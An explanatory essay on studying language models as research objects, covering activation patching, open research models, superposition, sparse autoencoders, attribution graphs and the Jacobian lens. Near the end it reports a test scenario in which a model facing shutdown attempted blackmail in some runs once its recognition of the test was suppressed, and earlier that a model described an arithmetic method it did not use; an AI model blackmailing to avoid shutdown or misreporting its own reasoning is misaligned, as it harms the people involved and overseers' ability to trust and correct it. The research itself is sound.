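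Claims about skill are hard to refute, but they give little reason to choose language models in particular, since almost any research on neural networks builds skill. Conjecture had more specific reasons for training its own large models. It wanted to vary their size to see how alignment techniques scaled, and it expected some properties to appear only in models close to the state of the art. It also had a commercial reason, since they helped it make products.

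Some researchers treat language models as objects of study without taking a view on AGI. A 2022 article in Communications of the ACM compared large models to alien organisms whose behaviour people are trying to decipher, after researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's reasoning. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, propose treating language models as complex, opaque organisms that people train rather than program, which would make prompting a behavioural science.

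This is a good reason to be curious about language models, but it doesn't show that they are representative. Biologists can learn about other animals from fruit flies because they have compared the species and found that they share many genes. Researchers have to compare language models with other networks in the same way.

### Systems already in use

The argument from present use depends least on findings generalising to other networks. If a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, a finding about that model matters to the hospital even if it holds for no other network. The same finding would have almost no value for the specimen argument, which treats language models as examples of trained networks in general.

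Simon and colleagues apply this to regulation. They think some regulation of AI will probably be necessary, and that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. EleutherAI was concerned with misuse, and argued that keeping language models from researchers would not stop people from using them to spread disinformation, but would hamper work on countermeasures.

A language model can receive far more different prompts than anyone can try, so good test results on a sample are weak evidence about rare failures, especially if someone is looking for prompts that cause them. This is a reason to understand models as well as test them. One objection is that people can test a system without understanding it, as regulators do when they approve poorly understood medicines on the basis of trials. Tests may well be enough for many uses of language models.

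An explanation can also come too late, for example if it takes two years to explain a model and the company replaces it after one. Redwood's answer was to keep the methods up to date, so that at every point before AGI people would have techniques that could guarantee the most powerful systems of the day would not do certain things. It suggested testing the best available techniques on the most capable systems every year, like a fire drill. The methods would still have to work on the next year's model. And if people switched to a different kind of AI, the argument from present use would apply to that kind instead.

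### Engines before thermodynamics

The scientific argument is that a working machine can lead people to laws they would not otherwise have looked for. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) credits the AI researcher Yann LeCun with pointing out that many sciences went through a phase of trial and error like AI's current one. Steam engines helped lead to the laws of thermodynamics, which turned out to apply to all physical phenomena. Shipbuilders refined their hulls for millennia before anyone had equations for the motion of fluids.

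Simon and colleagues add that the development of aeroplanes helped motivate a theory of aerodynamics, which then helped explain how birds fly. They think large neural networks also rely on principles that nobody understands yet, and that we may learn something about brains from these principles.

However, some of the science came before the better engines. Joseph Black measured quantities of heat before his friend James Watt built the separate condenser that made steam engines much more efficient. The examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the technologies that led to a great theory and forget the ones that didn't. Alchemy, Quanta Magazine's own example, helped prepare the way for chemistry, but alchemists also promised far more than they delivered.

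*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) draws a pessimistic lesson from the steam engine, arguing that for complex systems, practice comes before theory and may stay ahead permanently. Claude Shannon analysed next-letter prediction in 1948, yet no theory before 2020 predicted that next-token training would produce reasoning and conversation. But a theory can still explain an invention that nobody predicted, as thermodynamics eventually did for the steam engine.

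A more serious worry is that the laws may be easier to find in simpler networks. Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on an engine's efficiency in 1824 by reasoning about an idealised engine rather than examining the largest real ones. Researchers might similarly come across questions in language models and answer them by studying simpler networks.

Linguists make a related argument about the study of language. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) argues for using language models as model systems for how people learn and process language. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) calls language models a candidate "model organism", because there are no animal models for studying language.

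*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) replies that language models are useless for linguistics because they need vast amounts of data, while children need little. Other critics, whom Futrell and Mahowald answer, compare neural networks to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that could fit any planetary path and therefore didn't explain the paths planets actually take. If a network can learn to approximate anything, these critics argue, we learn nothing about language from its success with it. Even if the critics are right, the specimen argument still holds, because it concerns how the network works, whether or not people process language the same way.

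### When partial understanding becomes normal

Chris Olah's further reason for looking inside networks concerns the people who build them. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes it after long exchanges with him, though its author calls the account an interpretation. At the time, it was normal for builders to know nothing about how their own models worked inside. Olah thought that if it became normal to understand a model in part, the remaining ignorance might become "glaring and concerning".

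He compared this to building bridges. Someone who has only seen people pile up wood until it holds may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice if nobody has analysed the next one.

This would make partial success useful even if complete understanding is impossible. But partial understanding could also have the opposite effect if a developer who has seen a convincing explanation of one circuit assumes that the rest of the model is fine too. We can't tell from the bridge analogy which is more likely, because that depends on how developers and their employers react.

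Olah also expected more direct benefits. Developers could inspect a model before releasing it and retrain it if it had learned the wrong thing. His team at OpenAI practised this with an "auditing game". One researcher altered a network, for instance to label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another had to find the alteration by examining the network's internals, without seeing its errors. Olah accepted that better understanding would probably also speed up AI development, but he was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh this.

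He also guessed at how a network's capability affects how easy it is to interpret, which matters for choosing which networks to study. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are harder, he thought, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. More capable networks should become easier to interpret again, until they reach about human level and start to use concepts that are clear but alien to people. His evidence was that InceptionV1, an image network, is easier to interpret than the older and less capable AlexNet. If language models follow the same pattern, the most capable ones should be the best to study for now, but the findings might not apply to AI that goes well beyond human ability.

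## What makes a language model a good object for experiments, and what gets in the way?

Anyone who has a language model's weights can save every activation for every token of a sentence it processes. Neuroscientists studying how people understand a sentence can't observe a living brain in this detail. Brain scanners measure blood flow, averaged over a great many neurons and several seconds. Electrodes are more precise, but they reach very few neurons, and surgeons put them into human brains only for medical reasons.

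Researchers can change any part of a language model, for instance by holding one unit at zero for a single token, and then undo the change. Researchers who want to know what happens when part of the human language system stops working mostly have to wait for patients with strokes or other injuries, and the damage rarely matches the exact area they want to study.

A language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so researchers can repeat a trial from the same starting state. This is hard to do with people, because hearing a sentence once changes how they hear it the second time. If the program always picks the most probable token, the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. Sometimes it doesn't, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can affect the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001,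 while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server may group its additions differently from run to run, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference is occasionally enough to change which one is picked. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can usually prevent this.

A model is also a file, so researchers can make a hundred identical copies and fine-tune each one differently. If the developers kept the training data and saved the weights during training, researchers can also restart training from an earlier point with one thing changed.

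### Activation patching, step by step

Copying activations from one run into another is called activation patching. It depends on being able to record, change and repeat. Take two prompts that differ in one word:

- Prompt A: "The capital of France is"
- Prompt B: "The capital of Italy is"

Suppose that each word is one token, and that the model predicts "Paris" after A and "Rome" after B. A researcher who wants to know where the model keeps track of the country can proceed like this:

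1. Run the model on A. Save the running vector at each of the five positions, before the first block and after every block.
2. Run the model on B and note the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run it on B again, but pause after, say, the tenth block. Replace the vector at "Italy" with the one saved at "France" after the same block, and let the remaining blocks compute as usual.
4. Compare the probabilities with those from step 2.

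If "Paris" has become much more probable, the copied vector carried information about the country, and later blocks used it. Repeating the last two steps for every position and block shows where that information matters. For a model with 32 blocks, this takes 5 × 33 = 165 runs.

The architecture alone determines the edges of the map:

| Vector replaced in prompt B | Before the first block | After the last block |
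|---|---|---|
| "The", "capital" or "of" | No change | No change |
| "Italy" | Same prediction as for A | No change |
| "is" | No change | Same prediction as for A |

The first three words have identical vectors in both runs, since later tokens cannot influence earlier ones. Replacing the vector at "Italy" before the first block turns B into A. After the last block, the model predicts the next token from the vector at "is" alone, so the vector at "Italy" no longer matters. Attention heads must carry the information from "Italy" to "is" somewhere in between, and the map shows roughly in which blocks. The researcher can then patch the heads in those blocks one at a time.

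The size of the effect depends on how one measures it. Suppose that "Paris" has a probability of 0.02 and "Rome" 0.80 on B, that these are reversed on A, and that the patch changes them on B to 0.30 and 0.40 (numbers chosen for illustration). The patch raises the probability of "Paris" by 0.28, which is 36 per cent of the 0.78 difference between B and A. Researchers often use the difference between the two tokens' scores before softmax instead, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The patch changes this from ln(0.02/0.80) = −3.69 to ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29, and its value on A is +3.69. By this measure, the effect is 46 per cent of the difference between B and A.

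Patching shows where information matters, but not how the model uses it. It can also miss components that matter. If two heads both carry information about the country to the last position, replacing the output of just one may leave "Rome" as the top prediction, because the other head still supplies the country.

### Models released for research

Patching requires only the finished weights, but to study how a model learned, researchers also need its training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models that EleutherAI and its partners trained for this purpose. The team trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on a large collection of English text called the Pile and once on the Pile with near-duplicates removed.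 For each of the 16 models, they released 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one from every thousandth step. All sizes processed the same text in the same order, so researchers can look up which text a model had trained on by any checkpoint.

This let the team replay the last 7 per cent of training from a checkpoint, using the same text in the same order but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. Afterwards, the models relied less on gender stereotypes when deciding which occupation a pronoun referred to. The 6.9-billion-parameter model switched from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite, which is arguably still a bias. Biderman and colleagues point out that comparing models trained on two different datasets would not have isolated the effect of the pronouns, because many other things would have differed. They also caution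 that neither of their two tests of bias was designed for models that generate text.

The team also used the checkpoints to find when a model's accuracy begins to depend on how common something is in its training data. They asked questions such as "What is 24 times 7?" and averaged the accuracy over questions with the same first number. They then counted how often that number had occurred in the text up to each checkpoint. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with frequency after 65,000 steps, 45 per cent of the way through training. Smaller models largely lacked this correlation. For multiplication, the gap in accuracy between the most common tenth of numbers and the rarest tenth widened as training went on.

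With only the finished models, researchers could have found the correlation but not that it started late. A model that multiplied by a general procedure should do about as well on rare numbers as on common ones, so the widening gap suggests that these models relied at least partly on stored examples. The lack of a correlation in small models is less informative, because models with under a billion parameters got most answers wrong, and a model that fails on every number can't do better on the common ones.

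Because the order of the text was known, the team could also test whether models memorise more of what comes late in training. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. To their surprise, memorised passages were spread evenly over training. A developer therefore can't keep a model from memorising private text by putting it at the beginning, though doing so would let the developer detect the problem sooner.

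Other researchers have planted their own material in the training data. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes how a team from Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks. The rarest version of a task appeared once in every ten batches of text. Small models learned a little from each rare example, but the next updates on ordinary text overwrote it. Large models had already mastered most of the ordinary text, so those updates disturbed them less and they kept more of what they had learned from the rare examples.

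A finding may also depend on the random weights a model started from. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, an October 2026 study of how models acquire language, uses GPT-2 models that help address this problem. It explains that a Stanford team trained five small and five medium models, each from a different random seed. If all five models of the same size develop the same circuit, the random starting weights are unlikely to be the reason.

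Pythia is now old. Its models are base models and were trained on about 300 billion tokens, a fiftieth of what Llama 3.1 405B used. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a more modern family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit. Its models have 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the release includes the data and checkpoints from every stage of training, including the later training that teaches a model to reason at length before answering. This lets researchers study what reinforcement learning changes, which they can't do with Pythia alone.

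The largest recent release comes from IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of training data. In Switzerland, two universities and a supercomputing centre built models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. According to Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, their data, code and methods are all documented. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) presents five small models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, as a modern counterpart to Pythia. They are hybrids rather than pure transformers. An earlier hybrid from Ai2 (2026) combined attention with recurrent layers, which process text one token after another. It matched Olmo 3 on a common test of knowledge after training on 49 per cent fewer tokens.

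### What language adds

The points so far apply to other neural networks too, but language models have the advantage of using the same weights for many tasks. An image classifier with a thousand labels can only output one of those labels, while a language model can translate, multiply or write code depending on the prompt. Researchers can therefore test whether two tasks use the same attention heads without training a second network, which would differ in other ways.

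Researchers can also learn a lot about a model without access to its weights. For example, they can change one word of a prompt and run both versions a thousand times. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris compared interpretability to neuroscience, and the study of a model's behaviour alone to psychology. He thought the behavioural work would suit analytical people who love thinking about language but don't love mathematics or computer science.

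Well-chosen inputs can reveal which algorithm a network uses, as they did for the two exclusive-or networks, but choosing such inputs for a language model is much harder.

These models also interest people who study brains, because they process language. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, calls them a "candidate model organism" in a personal statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond*. Researchers have located the brain areas that process language, but they have struggled to work out the mechanisms without animals to experiment on. Her group found that language models' internal representations resemble those in the human brain during language processing. One of her proposals is to disable circuits in a language model and compare the resulting errors with those of patients with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage.

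"Candidate" is the right word because different algorithms could produce similar representations. The main text of *NeuroAI and Beyond* says that current models are not biologically, cognitively or developmentally plausible, and that small changes to a task can disrupt their performance when they wouldn't disrupt a person's.

An experiment on memory shows both the appeal and the risk of using models this way. When people learn that two things go together, the brain's representations of them may become more alike or less alike. One hypothesis is that the representations of moderately similar things become less alike, while those of very similar or very different things stay the same or become more alike. Testing this in people requires many pairs with precisely controlled similarity. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) note in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*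 that cost, tired participants and noisy measurements limit how many pairs an experimenter can use.

In a language model, they could search the vocabulary for suitable pairs. For each of six open models, they divided the range of similarity into 17 bands and found 12 pairs of tokens for each band. Each prompt repeated one pair many times and ended with its first token, so the model had to predict the second. As hypothesized, the vectors of moderately similar pairs moved apart. Nobody can list the competing associations in a person's brain, but in the models the team could measure how much each pair competed with other possible pairings by comparing it with a sample of 1,000 tokens.

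But the model's weights stayed fixed throughout, whereas learning in a brain changes the connections between neurons, so the same pattern may have a different cause. Terms from human memory can also mislead. Kolling and colleagues call the phases of their accuracy curves encoding, consolidation and forgetting. In one model, "forgetting" began after 40 repetitions, although all 40 were still in the prompt and available to attention. A person who forgets a phone number, by contrast, no longer has it in front of them. Calling the model's decline "forgetting" suggests a known cause, but the cause is unknown.

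This temptation is stronger when the model produces fluent sentences about itself. Suppose a researcher patches "France" into the prompt about Italy, gets "Paris", and asks the model why. The model might well reply with a confident paragraph about French history, but it answered "Paris" because the researcher overwrote a vector. A model's account of its own behaviour is more behaviour to explain, and researchers have to check it against other evidence before relying on it.

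### What outsiders cannot get at

The most widely used models are the least accessible. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* distinguishes closed models such as GPT and Claude from open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers publish the weights but not necessarily the data or code. Developers of fully open models publish those too. What an outside researcher can do depends on which kind it is:

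| Experiment | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and study the replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the same version for years | No | Yes | Yes |
| Record and change activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Compare checkpoints from training | No | Usually not | Usually |
| Replay training with a change | No | No | Yes, at a cost |

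OpenAI and Anthropic do not release their models for download or disclose the data and techniques behind them, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. Their own staff can still do everything in the table. Anthropic publishes some of what its staff find inside Claude, but nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments on the same weights, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results.

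Even behavioural studies of closed models are hard to repeat. A name such as ChatGPT refers to a service, and the company can replace the model behind it, edit the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, or add a filter without telling anyone. If the answers to a set of prompts change between March and June, an outsider cannot tell which of these happened. Once the company retires the model used in March, outsiders can no longer check the March results.

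Undisclosed training data cause trouble for open-weight models as well. If a test's questions were in the training data, a model may recite memorised answers. For example, a model that could solve half of a test's 100 questions would score 65 instead of 50 if it had memorised 30 of the answers and solved half of the other 70 questions. Ettinger and colleagues report that when a model's training data before reinforcement learning included the test, rewarding answers regardless of whether they were right could raise its score as much as rewarding correct ones. A researcher who didn't know about the data might conclude that the rewards had taught the model to reason. In their own experiments, Ettinger and colleagues filtered the reinforcement learning problems to remove text that overlapped with the training data.

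Cost matters too, though much more for some experiments than for others. Kolling and colleagues needed two H100s, Nvidia chips widely used in research, for about 15 days, which would cost about $1,440 at $2 per chip per hour. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million at the same price. Repeating the pronoun experiment on that model by replaying the last 7 per cent of its main pretraining phase would take nearly three days on all 1,024 chips and cost almost $140,000.

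Very large models need a lot of memory just to load. The weights of the largest model in *K2-Horizon* take up 758 gigabytes, so ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can only just hold them. Storing the weights with fewer digits saves memory but changes the activations a little. The memory requirement is one reason so much research uses models with a few billion parameters. Ai2 presents Olmicro as a way to study how abilities develop across model sizes without a large cluster.

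Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. For someone who wants to patch activations in a highly capable model, an open model is therefore nearly as good as the latest closed one. Open models are also recent enough to study as specimens of trained networks, since trained networks in general don't change much in four months. But a model with public weights can still have secret training data, and many of the strongest open models do.

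Studying an open model with the same test scores doesn't help a hospital that uses a closed one, because the open model has different weights and has usually had different later training, so it may fail on different patients' notes. If a new ability or failure first appears in a closed model, outsiders have to wait about four months before they can look inside a comparable model, while people are already using the closed one.

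## What has been found by looking inside language models?

A language model's activations come without labels, and labelling them one unit at a time mostly fails because a typical unit responds to many unrelated things. Most recent research therefore looks for features spread over many units, which researchers expect to find mainly because of superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two units but must represent three features of a text: whether it is in French, is about food, and is a question. The layer could use one unit for each of two features and drop the third. Or it could represent all three as directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for food and (−0.5, −0.87) for questions. Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −1/2.

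The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applies ReLU:

| Features present | Activations | French reads | Food reads | Question reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French and food | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

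When only French is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, so the reading is exactly right. When French and food are both present, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a later layer could still tell which features are present but would get their strengths wrong. When all three features are present, their directions cancel out and the information is lost.

How well this works depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others, and let the error be the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the true values. The error is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are. The expected error is 3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3, which simplifies to 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A layer that drops the third feature has an expected error of p. If p is 0.05, the expected error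 is 0.05 with a dropped feature and about 0.004 with overlapping directions. Overlap gives the smaller error until p reaches about 0.46, and most things a text can be about are far rarer than that.

The example also shows why single units are confusing. The first unit goes up for French and down for both food and questions, so no short label fits it.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Olah and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small trained networks and showed that a network can compute with features while their directions overlap. They also found evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a network to make mistakes. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes similar toy models with 1,000 features. The trained models stored each feature either at close to full length or hardly at all, and tended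 to keep the more frequent ones. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

### Recovering the features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It takes a vector of activations x and gives every feature in a large dictionary a strength, a₁, a₂ and so on, most of them zero. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. In its basic form, training adjusts both the directions and the rule for finding strengths to reduce

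loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time. Nobody specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should find. People, or other language models, label the features afterwards by reading texts on which each one is active.

As a side effect, the penalty can make training add features that the layer never had. In the toy layer, x is (0.5, 0.87) for a French text about food. A dictionary with the three correct directions reconstructs it exactly with two strengths of 1, so if λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.2. Adding (0.5, 0.87) as a fourth direction reduces the loss to 0.1, because only one strength of 1 is needed. If there is room in the dictionary, training will therefore tend to add a feature for "French text about food".

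In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during". They used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to look for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some. Larger dictionaries of features gave narrower features. A dictionary is therefore one way of dividing up the model's activations, and its features need not be the units in which the model computes.

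### From features to attribution graphs

To explain an answer, researchers need to know which features caused which others, not just which were active. Ameisen and colleagues trace these causes with attribution graphs. They first train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. The trained transcoders can then replace the feed-forward layers, with labelled features in place of unlabelled units. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

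Building a graph for one prompt goes roughly like this:

1. Run the model, record the active features and hold every attention head's shares fixed at the values they had in that run.
2. Add an "error node" for whatever the transcoders got wrong at each layer, so that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt.
3. Multiply each feature's strength by the weight that connects it to each later feature. If a "Texas" feature has strength 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 1.5 (numbers chosen for illustration). With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
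4. Remove the parts that hardly affect the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.
5. Group similar features by hand, label the groups, and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

The last step matters because the graph describes the substitute, which may reach the same output by a different route.

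Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features and turned on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Activation patching could have shown that something at that position mattered, but the graph also showed what it was. The graph also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step inference.

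In another experiment, the team asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the graphs, 20 were active in all three languages. When the team replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the original prompt. However, the replacement features had to be six times as strong as in the English prompt, which pushed the model well outside its normal range.

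### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Language models output one token at a time, so the researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written a word of the second line. They also affected words before the last one, including "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of change at any other token had no effect on the ending.

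In a larger test, the team took 25 poems at random and turned on the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. Some of these lines no longer rhymed. After a first line ending in "delight", for example, the model wrote about shelves of stories, "vibrant and green". That is good evidence that the features control the ending, but in those cases they overrode the rhyme that the plan was supposed to serve. (One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so perhaps the features represent the animal as much as the word.)

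How often the model plans is less clear. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems it examined. In the other half, the dictionary may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

At school, most people learn to add 36 and 59 from the right. Six and nine make 15, so write 5 and carry 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 gives 95. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets the same answer by two paths that run in parallel:

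| Path | What its features respond to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The model gets the answer by combining the two paths. One gives an estimate of the sum, 92, and the other gives its last digit, 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct sum. This method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

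Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing each path. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number left the features for the sum's rough size mostly unaffected, and suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. This separation is better evidence than the model's changed answers, because the school method has no step that estimates the sum. When the team suppressed the "ends in 6" feature, the model confidently answered 98, as if the 6 were another 9. The school method would also give 98 for 39 + 59, so this answer fits both methods. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, and the team warns against reading much into such results.

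When asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before, so the model had described a method it did not use. The mismatch could not be detected from the reply alone, which was fluent and ended in the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to do them.

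The circuit also suggests that the model does some of both things described earlier, memorising sums and learning a procedure. It seems to have memorised the table of one-digit sums, as many people do, and combines it with an estimate. It also uses the memorised sums in text that contains no written sum. For example, the feature for "6 plus 9" was active just before the model predicted the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing that feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998.

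### Words that never reach the output

An attribution graph explains one output token at a time, and someone has to interpret hundreds of features to read it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens. It lists words that the activations at a given point dispose the model to output, now or later, even if the model never outputs them.

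A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here show how each entry of the final vector would change if an entry of an earlier vector went up a little. The team computed these slopes for a thousand prompts, from every position to itself and all later ones, and averaged them into one matrix J per layer. For a vector h from that layer, the scores are, apart from a rescaling step,

scores = W · J · h

where W is the model's usual last set of weights, which turns a final vector into a score for each token. Averaging is what separates a general disposition to say "spider" from whatever a particular prompt happens to do with spiders.

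In one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has. In the middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team then swapped the vector's components in the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, this kind of swap produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

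The "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", in which case the exchange would also insert the answer. To check this, the team exchanged the answers' directions instead. That exchange took effect later in the model, by a median of about 17 per cent, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

The lens selects these directions by their influence on words, so it is unsurprising that they influence what a model reports. Their role in reasoning is more surprising. Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of each unspoken step by averaging activations over different prompts that implied it. They split this representation into a part made from 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, compared with 28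 per cent for swapping the remainder. When they also held the relevant lens directions at their normal values, swapping the remainder changed the answer as intended in 6 per cent of prompts.

Much of a model's work doesn't depend on these directions, even when they contain relevant information. The team showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The same pattern appeared in eight passages. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to close to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice tests or judgments of whether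 a text was positive or negative.

The title of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) refers to a theory from neuroscience in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The paper compares the lens directions to thoughts that people can describe and reason with, and the rest of the model's activity to automatic processes such as adjusting posture. Gurnee and colleagues say that transformers lack several features the theory describes, such as feedback loops within a single step, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the work as neuroscientists in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They had exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, and the paper changed partly in response, so their commentary is closer to a collaboration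 than to an outside replication. None of the results above depend on the comparison with brains.

People outside Anthropic can run the lens on open models. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example this way. One example does little to confirm a long paper, but it shows that the method doesn't require Anthropic's models.

The lens can reveal things that tests of behaviour miss. In one fictional scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the scenario. When the team removed the directions for these words, along with related ones, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which its written reasoning called the scenario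 a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. It still refused in the great majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds. The original score of zero therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test, which a developer could not have known from the score.

### How much is still unexplained

Reports of successful experiments give a flattering picture, since people rarely write up a graph that they couldn't read. Lindsey and colleagues are open about this. They say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases are successes, and that even those cover a small part of what the model does. Other measures also leave large gaps:

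| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of the largest transcoder | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Reconstruction error of the largest transcoder | Small 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Same top token after transcoders replace the feed-forward layers | Small 18-layer model | 50% |
| Variance of activations that lens directions account for | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Never more than 10% |

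The 50 per cent figure comes from prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so the easiest tokens don't inflate it. It is lower than the reconstruction error might suggest because errors in early layers feed into later ones. No comparable figure is available for Haiku. The team predicted the effects of an intervention reasonably well one layer later, but much less well many layers later.

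Some of the gaps arise because the graphs hold attention fixed, so they can't show why a head gave one token a large share of its attention. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Their graph correctly traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but this is uninformative because the graph omits the step in which heads attend to whatever followed the current word last time. Researchers had already found such heads in small transformers. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly shows that the model chose option B because a feature marked it as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

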